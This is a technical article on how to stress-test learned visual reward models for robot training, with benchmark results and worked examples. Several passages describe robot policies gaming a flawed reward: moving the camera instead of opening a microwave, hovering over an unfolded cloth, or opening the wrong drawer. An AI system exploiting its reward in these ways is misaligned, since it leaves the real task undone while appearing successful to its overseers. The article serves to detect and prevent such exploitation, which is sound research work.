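The other check is to show the robot something that looks like the target. In a search for a laptop, Qwen, another general vision-language model, gave high progress estimates too early, mostly because it detected a laptop where there was none. With a running maximum, one such mistake can leave no credit for the real steps. Yong and colleagues discard any estimate much higher than the median of its neighbours, such as the 0.9 in the sequence 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2. This removes momentary mistakes, but if the model mistakes a picture frame for a laptop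 for long enough, the median will be wrong too.

Yong and colleagues used these progress estimates only for the first 200,000 training steps, to give the value function a starting point. Training on the clock-type tasks ran for 50 million steps. Their robots did well, but the results are weak evidence of how a robot would behave if it received credit for sightings throughout training.

### Moving the camera

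In first-person video, the camera moves as the person does the task. Someone about to open a microwave turns towards it, walks up and looks down at the handle, so the late frames tend to show the microwave large and central. A reward trained on such clips could learn that a close, centred view means the task is nearly done. This is a shortcut, like relying on the hand at the handle, and a robot with a camera on its head or wrist can exploit it just by moving the camera.

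Rewards based on motion can correct for some of this, as Verghese and Atkeson did by subtracting the background's average motion. If a turn of the head shifts the background 12 pixels left and a point on the opening door 17 pixels left, subtracting leaves the door's own movement of 5 pixels.

The correction works less well when the wearer walks forward. Points on the left of the image then drift left and points on the right drift right, so their average motion is close to zero and subtracting it removes almost none of the movement. A sideways step causes a different error, because near objects shift further across the image than the wall behind them. Verghese and Atkeson's robot experiments don't test how much of these errors remains, because the reward used a camera looking over the robot's shoulder instead of one on the moving arm.

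A simple way to test a finished reward for camera motion is to score the scene with the arm parked and the microwave door shut, then change only the camera's position or angle. The scene can be scored again after panning the camera a few degrees, after shifting it a few centimetres and after moving it towards the microwave. Cropping or warping a recorded image is quicker but can't reproduce the way near objects shift relative to far ones, so it is worth moving the real camera at least once.

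When the reward uses a goal image, the direction of camera movement matters. If the goal photograph was taken from the robot's usual camera position, almost any movement makes the current image less like it and lowers the score. That shows the reward is sensitive to camera position, but not that a robot could gain by moving the camera. A tester can check this by taking the goal photograph from a second position and then moving the camera there while the door stays shut. If the score rises most of the way to that of a completed task, the robot can earn most of the reward by moving the camera instead of opening the door.

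It also helps to compare the shut and open doors from both camera positions. Suppose they score −10 and −1 from the usual position, and −14 and −5 from the new one. Moving the camera lowered both scores by 4, but O, the difference between them, is still 9. A reward like VIP's, which is based on changes in score, is therefore unaffected as long as the camera then stays still. If the new scores are instead −14 and −12, O has fallen to 2, and the reward responds much less to the door opening.

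### What viewpoint experiments have found

No published experiment appears to isolate camera motion in VIP, in LIV or in R3M, another image network trained on Ego4D. *VIP* (2022) comes closest, with an appendix that counts how often the distance to the goal image rises between consecutive frames when it should fall. VIP has the fewest such rises on Ego4D. But the camera moves as the task progresses in those videos, so either one could explain a steady fall in distance.

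The clearest tests are of rewards trained on robot data. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took videos of successful attempts, altered the view or the lighting but not the task, and measured how much the reward changed. They compared their own reward, DiTaR, with ReWiND and with two rewards based on predicting video, VIPER and Diffusion Reward.

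| Change in reward | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shifted, simulation | 24.3% | 42.8% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| Camera shifted, real robot | 4.2% | 32.3% | 10.2% | 60.8% |
| Camera turned 8°, simulation | 28.3% | 44.7% | 40.9% | 55.0% |
| Camera turned 8°, real robot | 4.3% | 34.7% | 16.1% | 30.0% |
| Heavy lighting change, simulation | 19.4% | 39.3% | 49.7% | 30.1% |
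| Heavy lighting change, real robot | 1.6% | 21.0% | 29.5% | 10.2% |

Bumping a tripod can easily turn the camera by about 8 degrees, so the figures suggest that the older rewards are unreliable outside a fixed rig. DiTaR does better in every row. It uses two networks that compress video. The first is trained to help a decoder reconstruct upcoming frames. The decoder also receives the written instruction, so this network tends to keep what the instruction leaves out, such as the lighting. Li and colleagues then freeze the first network, remove the instruction from the decoder's input and train the second network to supply the missing information. The reward uses only the second network's output and rises as the video more closely fits the motion DiTaR predicts for the task.

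That design may not fully explain the better numbers. DiTaR trained mostly on three large collections of real robot video with a variety of cameras, while the other rewards in the simulated tests trained on expert videos of the tested tasks. Training on more viewpoints could account for some of the difference. When Li and colleagues replaced the second network with a plain compression network, success in simulation fell from 94.3% to 67.2%, but that experiment measured learning, not stability when the camera moves.

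A score that never changes would also get 0% in every row, so Li and colleagues also shuffle frames within short stretches of video, which should lower the reward. In simulation, shuffling lowered DiTaR's reward by 22.2%, while turning the camera changed it by 28.3%. On real robot video, shuffling lowered it by 3.2%, and shifting the camera changed it by 4.2%. Even DiTaR's reward, the steadiest in the table, therefore changes about as much when the camera moves slightly as when the frames are shuffled.

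Enlarging a video makes the camera seem closer without changing progress on the task. In one example, enlarging a simulated video of a button press by a factor of 1.25 raised Diffusion Reward's score over much of the attempt, lowered VIPER's and ReWiND's, and barely changed DiTaR's. This is a single video, but it suggests that moving the camera closer doesn't raise every learned reward.

Other evidence is more limited. *MARVL* (2026) switched between camera viewpoints every five steps of an ideal attempt and found that a raw vision-language reward fluctuated drastically, while the reward from its own fine-tuned network stayed consistent. *RARM* (2026) added glare, a green tint, a black box and a perspective warp to the frames of one successful attempt, and its progress estimates still rose in nearly a straight line. This suggests the estimates are stable, but a reward that only counted frames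 would have given the same result.

A general video model used as a reward has the more basic problem of telling a moving camera from a moving scene. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) generated videos of motionless scenes, then panned, tilted or zoomed the view and asked models to name the camera motion. The models struggled even with these clean examples. The study didn't test rewards, but the same videos would make a good test of one, because a progress score shouldn't rise in any of them.

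### Familiar scenes

A reward can also rise because a scene resembles the ones in which people succeeded, or because the light matches that of the goal image. The easiest check is to score the untouched starting scene, an unrelated room and the finished task. Suppose a reward that compares images with text gives 0.12 to a hallway, 0.26 to the kitchen with the microwave shut and 0.28 with it open. Most of the score then comes from the kitchen, and a robot that receives this score at every step gets 93% of the maximum for standing still. Rewarding changes in score instead would fix this, but opening the door would then earn only 0.02, and flickering light could easily change the score by more than that.

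The next step is to change the surroundings by hanging a sheet behind the microwave, switching on a different lamp or covering the counter with a patterned cloth, and to score the door both shut and open each time. The hardest version compares the shut door in the goal image's lighting with the open door in different lighting. The open door should still score higher.

Texture alone can determine whether an image-text reward is usable. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues used CLIP's similarity between the current image and a sentence as the reward, a method they call VLM-RM. They tested it in MountainCar, a simulation in which a car has to get up a hill. The reward was highest at the top, but it rose much more regularly on the way there after they replaced the plain drawing with realistic textures.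 The car's position, which is the task state, was the same in both versions.

They also tried to remove the scene from the score. The user writes a second sentence that describes the setting without the goal, and the method gives more weight to the direction from that sentence's embedding to the goal sentence's embedding. *MARVL* applies a related projection to robot tasks. On ideal attempts, its raw CLIP reward often fell as the robot approached the goal, while the projected reward rose steadily.

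Minecraft provides another, unintended test of texture. Fan and colleagues asked the original CLIP, which had never trained on Minecraft, to sort attempts into successes and failures. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of successes a method finds with the share of its reported successes that are correct. CLIP scored 98.4 out of 100 on finding an ocean and 80.6 on digging a hole, but only 48.7 on finding a portal and 54.1 on laying carpet. With equal numbers of successes and failures, calling every attempt a success would score 66.7. Fan and colleagues suggest that oceans and holes in the game have textures like real ones. Agents trained with CLIP as the reward never succeeded at tasks with the game's animals and monsters, which look very different from real creatures.

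A familiar background can earn reward even when the target is missing. Jiang and colleagues found that an agent trained with the official MineCLIP to hunt a chicken tended to keep looking at the sky. They attribute this to YouTube clips whose narration doesn't match the picture. After they retrained MineCLIP on cleaner pairs, hunting success rose from 0 to 15.3%. That supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the cleaning also favoured clips in which the named object looked large. Scoring empty sky against "hunt a chicken" would have exposed the problem before any agent training.

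RoboCLIP, a 2023 method by Sontakke and colleagues, gives one score at the end of an attempt for how well the whole video matches a sentence or a demonstration video. A robot therefore can't accumulate reward by holding a view that scores well. The demonstration can show a person instead of the robot, so the reward must work to some extent across different scenes. But every attempt by one robot in one room has the same background, so learning there doesn't show how a different background would affect the score.

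Fan and colleagues tested trained agents, but not the reward itself, in 27 combinations of new weather, lighting and terrain. The success rate stayed at about 65% for milking a cow but fell from 83.5% to 55.9% for hunting one. An agent can fail in a new landscape even if its reward is sound, so testing the reward still requires scoring the same task state against different backgrounds.

Recorded video allows a similar check without changing anything in the room. *EgoVITA* (2025), a method for training models to plan and verify actions in first-person video, pairs each described action with frames from the same scene that show a different action. The background and objects match, so the model can't use them to tell which action is shown. A suitable clip for testing a microwave reward would show someone in the same kitchen wiping the front of the closed microwave door.

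## Testing the reward on attempts that almost succeed

Many rewards can distinguish wiping the front of a closed microwave from opening it because the two look so different. Near-misses are harder to tell from successes. To test whether a reward can distinguish them, researchers can film matched pairs of attempts that share a visual cue but differ in whether the robot completes the task. A reward that depends only on the cue gives both attempts about the same score.

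Liang, Lin and colleagues built their November 2026 benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, around four such contrasts. The table gives a household version of each.

| Contrast | Successful attempt | Matched recording | What a sound reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion without its effect | A cloth wipes sauce off the counter | The cloth makes the same strokes over clear plastic, with the sauce underneath | Scores the clean counter higher |
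| Right action, wrong object | Asked for the bowl, the robot puts the bowl in the microwave | Asked for the bowl, it puts the mug in the microwave | Scores the bowl higher |
| Success later undone | The fridge door opens and stays open | The fridge door opens just as far, then swings shut | Drops as the door shuts and ends lower than for the open door |
| Decisive evidence out of view | A camera facing the shelf shows the plate arriving | A camera behind the robot records the same attempt | Gives no verdict, or a less certain one, for the second camera |

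Both attempts in a pair should last the same length of time and end with the arm in the same pose. Otherwise a reward could pass the test by measuring time or the arm's position. The plastic sheet helps because the robot can replay exactly the same strokes.

Wrong-object pairs often need no new video. If the reward takes an instruction, you can score the video of the bowl twice, once with an instruction naming the bowl and once with one naming the mug. If it takes a goal image, you can swap the image. But with an image-text reward such as LIV, one sentence may score higher than another on almost any picture. Filming both objects and keeping the instruction fixed avoids that problem.

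VIP should pass the fridge test easily. Once the door has shut and the arm has returned, the image is the same as at the start, so the score is too. Robometer's input still includes frames of the open door, so its score can stay higher than it was at the start.

Most rewards always return a number, even when the camera has a bad view of the task. For these rewards, it helps to film both a successful and a failed attempt from the bad camera. If the two look the same from there, they should get the same score, and if that score is high, the reward is crediting something the camera never showed.

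A reward that ignores the difference will still put about half the pairs in the right order by luck. With ten pairs of one kind, it has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right, so ten is a reasonable minimum for each kind.

### The videos and evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K

The benchmark's videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on real robots and grades each attempt. Liang and colleagues drew 1,500 of its 44,461 attempts, with grades from zero to full completion, and annotators chose which to keep. The final set has 1,117 videos covering 52 tasks and five kinds of robot. Each camera view counts as a separate video, as does each version with a narrower instruction, so there are far fewer separate attempts, a little over 200 judging by the percentages they report.

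An ordinary sample of robot failures would contain few of these contrasts. Liang and colleagues divided the videos into one-second steps and found 1,702 in which the task state got worse. About half marked the end of a failed attempt, and another 41% followed a drop or a failed release. Only 54 followed a placement in the wrong spot, 66 followed the loss of something the robot had already achieved, and 15 followed an action that had no effect. The four test suites therefore deliberately include a higher share of the rarer cases.

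Unlike VIP and LIV, none of the 27 evaluators learned only from human video, but at least three methods used some. VLAC learned from robot and human video, and *Large Reward Models* from robot, human and simulated demonstrations. Robometer's million trajectories include 37,030 from the human video dataset EPIC-KITCHENS, according to Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues. RynnValue was trained on what Liang, Lin and colleagues call "embodied video", which may or may not show people.

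They list no human video for the other specialised rewards. One of those, TOPReward, uses a general vision-language model without reward training, as GVL does. The remaining eight evaluators are seven general models and Jev 1.14, a model from TypeSafe AI that assigns probabilities to fixed answers.

### Detecting rises and falls

The main test checks whether the score and the task state move in the same direction over each one-second step. For example, if the robot drops the bowl and the task state gets worse, the score should fall over the same second. The task state changed in 17,381 steps and improved in 90.2% of them.

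With so many rises, a useless predictor can look respectable. One of the benchmark's controls ignores the video and always predicts a rise. It finds every rise, and 90.2% of its predictions are correct, so its F1 score for rises is

2 × 0.902 × 1 / (0.902 + 1) = 0.948

Its F1 for falls is zero, so its Macro-F1, the average of its two F1 scores, is 0.474. That is higher than the scores of 9 of the 18 specialised rewards that ran on a single camera. The elapsed-time control also rises at every step, so it too misses every fall.

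The table lists seven of the evaluators. Its last column shows false credit, the share of failures that scored at least as high as the median success. This column covers 34 failures in which the robot's motion had no effect or the robot broke a condition of the instruction, such as which object to move or where to put it.

| Evaluator | Rises found | Falls found | Predicted falls that were real | Failures scored like successes |
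|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 74.8% | 47.2% | 17.2% | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 59.8% | 24.4% | 73.6% | 6% |
| Robometer | 87.1% | 26.3% | 18.1% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the whole video | 84.9% | 23.7% | 69.7% | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | 91.6% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 50% |
| TOPReward | 55.8% | 50.3% | 11.1% | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | 42.3% | 28.5% | 12.0% | 72% |

TOPReward finds half the falls, but mostly because it predicts so many. Only 11.1% of its predicted falls were real, compared with 9.8% for random guesses. In the last column, one attempt accounts for 3%, so the first four rows are too close to rank, but the gap between them and the last three rows is much larger.

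Detecting falls, such as a dropped bowl, and judging the final result are separate skills. VLAC-Cut had the best F1 for falls among the specialised rewards on one camera, but it scored half the failures like successes. RoboReward found only 4.4% of the falls, partly because it grades from 1 to 5 and its output stayed the same in 73% of steps. But 93% of the attempts it ranked in the top tenth were fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection, so it is still useful for sorting finished recordings.

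Having some human video in the training data doesn't predict the result. Robometer scored 9% of the failures like successes, the progress version of *Large Reward Models* 56% and VLAC-8B 72%. These methods differ in too many other ways to show what the human video contributed.

A general model's results depend heavily on how it is asked. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given the whole video, it rarely predicted a fall but was usually right when it did. When it was given only two frames a second apart, it found more of the falls (35.5%), but only 32.6% of the falls it predicted were real. All seven general models showed the same trade-off.

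### Why wrong placements are harder than drops

Some evaluators predict falls very often, so finding 30% of the drops may mean little. Liang and colleagues therefore compared how often each evaluator found one kind of fall with how often it predicted a fall overall. An evaluator that guessed at random would have the same rate for both.

Every general model beat its overall rate by 10 to 36 percentage points on the 704 falls after a drop or failed release, but none beat it by more than 4 points on the 54 falls after a placement in the wrong spot. When given the whole video, the general models found 0 to 6% of the wrong placements. The specialised rewards did somewhat better, but none found more than half. Robometer and the smaller VLAC model led them, each 19 points above its overall rate.

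An evaluator can recognize a dropped object as a setback without knowing the instruction, but a product in the wrong basket looks like a finished job unless the evaluator compares the basket with the instruction. In one video of this wrong-basket error, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress. Of the evaluators plotted for that video, only VLAC-Cut ended near zero.

Lost successes were easier to detect than wrong placements. Robometer detected 55% of them, and the larger model from *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* detected 68%, both far above their overall rates. RoboReward detected none. But all 66 falls came from seven attempts, so one unusual video could change these figures considerably. In the clearest example, a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. Scores from five of the nine evaluators plotted for that attempt dropped to 0.05 or below, but scores from VLAC-Cut and another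 specialised reward, PRIMO-R1, ended higher than before the crash.

The videos with narrower instructions can test the reward without a failed attempt. If the robot has put the bowl in the microwave but hasn't shut the door, it has completed "put the bowl in the microwave" but not "put the bowl in the microwave and shut the door". The first instruction should therefore score higher on the same frame. In 322 comparisons like this, the general models given the whole video scored the completed instruction higher 68 to 90% of the time. VLAC-Cut did so 39% of the time, and the four Robo-Dopamine models 29 to 38%.

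### When the camera misses the result

To measure the effect of a bad view, Liang and colleagues paired each of 347 videos that showed only part of the evidence, or none, with a clear view of the same attempt. The less informative view lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of the 26 evaluators tested.

In one successful attempt, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. The front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the drawer front and doesn't show the placement. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view. Giving a low score is safer than reporting a false success, but it treats missing evidence as evidence of failure. A robot trained on the wrist-view scores would get almost no reward for doing the task correctly.

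In another 22 videos, the camera showed none of the task. When asked about pairs of frames, six of the seven general models still predicted a rise in 55 to 99% of steps, and Jev 1.14 did so in 96%. Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1 predicted a rise in 60 to 66%. None of the evaluators had a way to answer that the view was insufficient.

The result for pairs of frames is partly due to the prompt, which told the general models to choose between better and worse, with no third option, so they had to guess. When they saw the whole video and could repeat a score, their scores stayed nearly flat, rising in at most 7.2% of steps. Flat scores are sensible when the camera doesn't show whether the task is progressing, but the direction test marks them wrong because the task was moving forward out of sight. The test should therefore have a separate score for views that lack this evidence.

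More cameras help if the reward has separate inputs for them. On attempts with three cameras, the four Robo-Dopamine models gained 0.07 to 0.10 in Macro-F1 and SOLE-R1 gained 0.05. All five did better with a poor main view and two extra cameras than with one clear view. Flora-Rewarder, which receives the views tiled into one image, didn't improve.

### Changing the object in the instruction

Attempts on the wrong object are worth testing in larger numbers, and changing the instruction makes such a test easy to build. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, generated 500 simulated videos in which a robot arm moves one of two objects on a table. They scored each video with the correct instruction and again with one that named the other object. They confirmed in the simulator that the gripper never approached the other object, so the second score should stay flat.

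With the wrong instruction, Robometer's score rose during 76% of the video's length, even though its training data included videos from the same simulator. With the correct instruction, its frame-order correlation was 0.983. R²VLM, which Liang and colleagues list as trained partly on Ego4D, did worse on another measure. Its average peak score with the wrong instruction was 0.05 higher than its average final score with the correct one.

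A reward that stays flat with the wrong instruction may also be weak with the correct one. The progress version of the reward in *Large Reward Models* rose only 10.7% of the time with the wrong instruction, but it rose only 15.9% of the time with the correct instruction, although the robot was making progress at every step. Judging the reward requires both figures, just as the arm test requires both A and O.

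Hu and colleagues got much better results from a general model, Qwen3.6-27B, by changing how it processes the video. One run of the model lists events and the frames that support each. A second run, which isn't given the first run's full reasoning, rechecks those frames and the ones around them, corrects the list and then assigns progress. With this method, the score was rising 8% of the time for the wrong instruction and 91% of the time for the correct one.

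The same procedure can check another reward's scores. When Hu and colleagues used it to correct Robometer's scores, the rate of false rises fell from 76% to 8.5%. The procedure suits recorded attempts better than live training because it uses later frames to determine what happened earlier, and it needed about 25 model calls per attempt on longer simulated tasks.

The test is easy, since there are only two objects and the robot ignores one of them. A reward that fails it will probably fail in a kitchen too. Passing is weaker evidence that a reward will work with two neighbouring drawers that look alike.

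### How an average hides near-misses

In *CRITICHACK* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues simulated a robot whose task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The upper drawer already stood partly open. The robot opened the middle drawer in 88 of 512 attempts (17.2%). In another 72 (14.1%), it failed but pulled the upper drawer further out, which Luo and colleagues call a wrong-object failure. The other 352 attempts also failed, and most of them made little progress.

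Robometer scored every attempt. The AUROC of those scores is the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 against all failures, which many people would accept, but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures alone, barely better than guessing.

The overall figure is a weighted average:

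A = λA_SW + (1 − λ)A_SN

A_SW is the AUROC of successes against wrong-object failures, and A_SN is the AUROC of successes against the other failures. The weight λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Failures make up 100 − 17.2 = 82.8% of the attempts, so

λ = 14.1 / 82.8 ≈ 0.17

Rearranging the formula gives the missing term:

A_SN = (0.850 − 0.17 × 0.539) / 0.83 ≈ 0.91

Robometer is good at recognising attempts in which little happened. These make up 83% of the failures, so the overall AUROC is a poor measure of how well Robometer handles attempts on the wrong drawer. If every wrong-object failure scored higher than every success, A_SW would be zero, but the overall AUROC would still be about 0.76.

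Something close to that happened in a second set of 20,992 attempts, which used a different starting policy and drawer layout. The overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so a failure of this kind usually outscored a success. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 opened the wrong drawer.

A reward can encourage near-misses even if successes score slightly higher. In the first set, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and the other failures about 0.18. A robot that usually achieves nothing can more than triple its score by opening the wrong drawer.

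Luo and colleagues turn this into a check to run before training. The researcher records a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, labels the wrong-object failures and compares their average score with the average of all attempts. Here the wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the check flags Robometer. If the robot mainly chooses between two objects, as when it stacks either a red cube or its neighbour, it is better to compare the wrong-object failures with the successes. On a physical robot, a person can label the videos. In 120 real attempts, the wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and all attempts 0.10.

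Changing the instruction to "pick up the cup" reduced Robometer's scores for the same drawer videos to almost nothing, so the instruction does affect the scores. But with "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher than videos of the top one opening. Robometer seems to respond to the kind of task but not to which drawer the instruction names. Subtracting one instruction's score from the other's made the ranking worse.

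LIV, the one reward in the study trained only on human video, had a similar problem in a stacking task. The instruction named a bright red cube, and a blue cube lay nearby. One policy stacked the red cube in 20 of 64 attempts and the blue one in 21, and its average LIV similarity was −0.170. Another policy, trained on the true outcome, stacked the red cube 63 times and never the blue one, but its average was lower, at −0.178. The average also fell in the other three comparisons of this kind. The differences are small, and the final images may have differed in other ways, such as the position of the arm.

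### Putting the other objects back

A wrong-object failure scores well because an object that should have stayed still has moved. Luo and colleagues remove that movement from the pictures that Robometer scores. The simulator saves its full state at each of the eight frames that Robometer uses. After the attempt, the software reloads each state, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and renders the picture again. The robot and the named object stay where they were. Robometer then scores the new pictures with the original instruction.

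If the robot opened the upper drawer, the re-rendered pictures show its arm pulling at nothing, with all the drawers where they began. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. The average score of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on Robometer's original score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on the re-rendered score raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 1.9.

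Luo and colleagues also tried giving zero reward whenever an object not named in the task moved by more than a millimetre. That failed because 85 of the 88 successful attempts had nudged another drawer. Re-rendering instead shows the nudged drawer in its original position and keeps the credit for the middle drawer.

The repair works without success labels or changes to Robometer, but it requires a simulator that can restore saved states, a list of the objects in the scene and a way to tell which ones the instruction mentions. A camera recording of a real kitchen provides none of these, so the method works only for training in simulation, though the resulting policy can run on a real robot.

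Re-rendering also can't correct an attempt that moves the right object to the wrong place, because it leaves the named object where the robot put it. Some tasks also require moving things the instruction doesn't mention, such as opening the microwave door to put a bowl inside. If the door counts as a separate object from the microwave, re-rendering would show it closed again and could hide the bowl from the camera. To prevent this, someone has to list the door as part of the task before using the method.

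## Mapping the reward around an unfinished task

Re-rendering can produce images of every combination of arm position and task state, including those that never occurred during the attempt. Scoring these images gives a map of the reward, called a reward landscape. The arm test covers only the four corners of this map, while the robot spends most of its training between them. At the corners, the arm is either parked or at its finishing pose, and the door is either shut or open.

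### Drawing the map

Folding a cloth corner to corner is a good example because VIP's reward once led a real robot to skip the grasp in this task. The map's horizontal axis is the gripper's distance from its pose in the goal image, which the joint sensors measure. The vertical axis is the task state, in this case how far the first corner has moved towards the opposite one. Seven arm positions and five stages of folding give 35 cells, and each cell needs an image.

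On a real robot, a person can lay the corner in place by hand for each stage and send the arm to the same seven positions. In simulation, software can restore a saved state, move the arm and the cloth separately, and render the picture, much as Luo and colleagues did to put objects back where they started. Some combinations are physically impossible, such as a gripper inside a closed drawer, so those cells stay blank.

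The next step is to score the images, colour each cell by its score and draw a second map of true completion on the same grid. True completion is constant along each row, because moving the arm alone doesn't fold the cloth. If the reward changes along a row, it is responding to the arm or to the arm hiding the cloth. A modest rise near the corner the robot has to grasp is useful partial credit, but a rise to the level of a folded cloth is false credit. Rewards that use several frames again need video, so each cell needs a short clip in which the arm approaches in a similar way.

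A single axis for the arm's distance from the goal pose leaves out direction, so it groups together all gripper positions 20 cm away. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (2024) instead draws a separate map for each task state, plotting the predicted reward at sampled tool positions on a horizontal plane, first with two spheres left in the scene and then with one. That reward uses 3D points instead of camera images, but the same kind of map can be drawn for any reward. When the cloth is flat, the predicted reward should be highest over the corner to grasp, not the corner where the fold ends.

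Other maps use the states that a robot met in training. *SLOPE* (2026) compresses these states to the two directions in which they vary most and plots the predicted reward along those directions. It leaves out successful states, whose high rewards would distort the plot. One of its three reward models, from a method called TD-MPC2, produced an almost flat map. All three models come from reinforcement learning in which the agent plans with a learned model, not from video pretraining. Such a map can reveal a flat reward, but each axis may combine changes in the arm and the object, so the map can't show which one causes a slope.

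A local probe takes less work than a full map. In *DenseReward* (2026), the simulator tries 28 candidate actions at each step, mostly small movements in different directions. The reward model scores each result, and the robot carries out the action with the highest score. The test measures how close the gripper gets to a can, cup or lemon, so a reward that depended only on the arm could pass it. Repeating the probe with the object already in the gripper, and measuring the object's distance from its destination, would also test the task-state axis.

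### Reading the shapes

| Shape | How it looks for the cloth | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| False peak | The score is high with the gripper over the far corner and the cloth flat | The robot goes there and stops |
| Flat area | The score is the same for a flat and a half-folded cloth | The robot has to find the next step by chance |
| Slope along the wrong axis | The score rises towards the goal pose in every row but barely differs between rows | The robot learns the arm's final pose first and may never learn the fold |
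| Isolated spike | One cell scores far above its neighbours | Little happens until the robot finds it |
| High score after failure | The corner slips out of the gripper and the score doesn't drop | The robot has little reason to avoid slips |

The last shape depends on the order of events, so it is easiest to see in a curve of score against time. *PF-RL* (2026) plots such curves for robot attempts with missed grasps and slipping objects. Its learned value levels off or falls after the mistake, then rises once the robot recovers. A fall removes credit, but if the score only levels off after a missed grasp, the robot keeps all the credit it earned for the approach.

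*ProgAgent* (2026) plots the reward for an expert attempt, a successful attempt and a failed one. The failed attempt's reward stays low and flat, which is right for a robot that makes no progress, but a near-miss should be plotted separately.

A spike in the reward map may be camera noise, which a tester can check by photographing the same scene again. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023) smooths its learned rewards slightly, then checks whether the highest point lies within one grid cell of the true goal, for 160 combinations of maze, goal and training run. This check is easy to copy but is worth running on the unsmoothed map too, because a robot in training receives the unsmoothed reward.

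A reward can peak in roughly the right place and still fail to train an agent. CLIP's reward did this with the plain drawing of MountainCar, where its slope was irregular and Rocamonde and colleagues could not train the agent to succeed. When they used realistic textures and applied their correction for the background, the agent succeeded every time for most strengths of the correction.

### A model with two parts

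The following model is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Suppose the embedding has two perpendicular parts, one for the arm's position and one for the state of the cloth. The distance to the goal image is then

d = √(a² + c²)

where a is the arm's distance from its goal pose and c is the cloth's distance from being folded, both measured in the embedding. The goal image shows the gripper above the folded cloth. At the start, a is 0.9 and c is 0.3.

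| Situation | a | c | d | Gain since the start | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.949 | 0 | 0% |
| Gripper at goal pose, cloth unfolded | 0 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.649 | 68% |
| Cloth folded, arm withdrawn | 0.9 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.049 | 5% |
| Cloth folded, gripper at goal pose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.949 | 100% |

A robot that hovers over the unfolded cloth earns about 13 times as much as one that folds it and moves its arm away.

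If the cloth's part of the distance is multiplied by a weight w, hovering leaves a distance of 0.3w, while folding the cloth and withdrawing leaves 0.9. This order therefore reverses, and folding earns more, once w exceeds 3.

| Weight on the cloth | Hovering, cloth unfolded | Folded, arm withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 17% |
| 3 | 29% | 29% |
| 6 | 11% | 55% |

In this model, folding the cloth raises the reward by 0.049 with the arm away but by 0.300 with the gripper at the goal pose, because squaring makes the larger part dominate. A small O in the arm test, which is measured with the arm away, can therefore come from a reward that responds clearly to the cloth once the gripper is at the goal pose.

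From hovering, the robot has to go back for the first corner before it can fold the cloth. If a is 0.6 at that corner, the distance rises from 0.300 to 0.671 on the way, so the robot loses more than half of what it gained. Hovering still doesn't look like a peak on this map, because folding the cloth from there would raise the score by another 0.3. Traps are easier to see if the map has arrows for the moves the robot can actually make, since a cell is a trap if every arrow out of it leads to a lower score.

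### Why the last image decides the total

Over an attempt with T steps, the changes in score that VIP pays for add up to

[S(o₁) − S(o₀)] + [S(o₂) − S(o₁)] + … + [S(o_T) − S(o_{T−1})] = S(o_T) − S(o₀)

Every image between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). In the two-part model, a robot that folds the cloth and stops at the goal pose earns 0.949. If the attempt continues while the robot withdraws its arm, it loses 0.900 of that. Ending the attempt as soon as the cloth is folded avoids the loss but requires another way to detect success.

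The cancellation is exact only if all steps count equally. Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards less, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. Ma and colleagues split VIP's reward to show what this does:

R = [γS(o_{t+1}) − S(o_t)] + (1 − γ)S(o_{t+1})

The part in square brackets speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The rest rewards the robot at every step according to the score, so reaching a high score early also increases its total reward.

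In the two-part model, that can make hovering the better choice. Suppose the robot needs 10 steps to reach the goal pose directly. To fold the cloth, it needs 10 steps to reach the first corner, 5 to grasp it and 15 to carry it across. The score rises evenly while the arm moves and stays constant during the grasp. With γ = 0.98, folding is worth 0.69 and hovering 0.59. With γ = 0.96, folding is worth 0.51 and hovering 0.54, so a robot that maximises this reward would leave the cloth unfolded.

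A γ of 0.96 is realistic. *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* (Biza, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used it in simulated experiments, although the robot also received a separate reward for true success, which increases the incentive to finish.

They also compared using the change in score as the reward with using the score itself at every step. The two did about equally well at picking up a cube in two simulators, but the change in score did much better on two harder tasks, moving a can and stacking blocks.

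### What published curves leave out

The best-known plots of VIP's reward, from 2022, show the distance to the final image falling during successful videos. Ma and colleagues call a step where the distance rises a "bump". On their robot videos, 24% of steps were bumps with VIP, compared with 32% with R3M and 44% with CLIP. Fewer bumps make it easier for a robot to follow a successful path.

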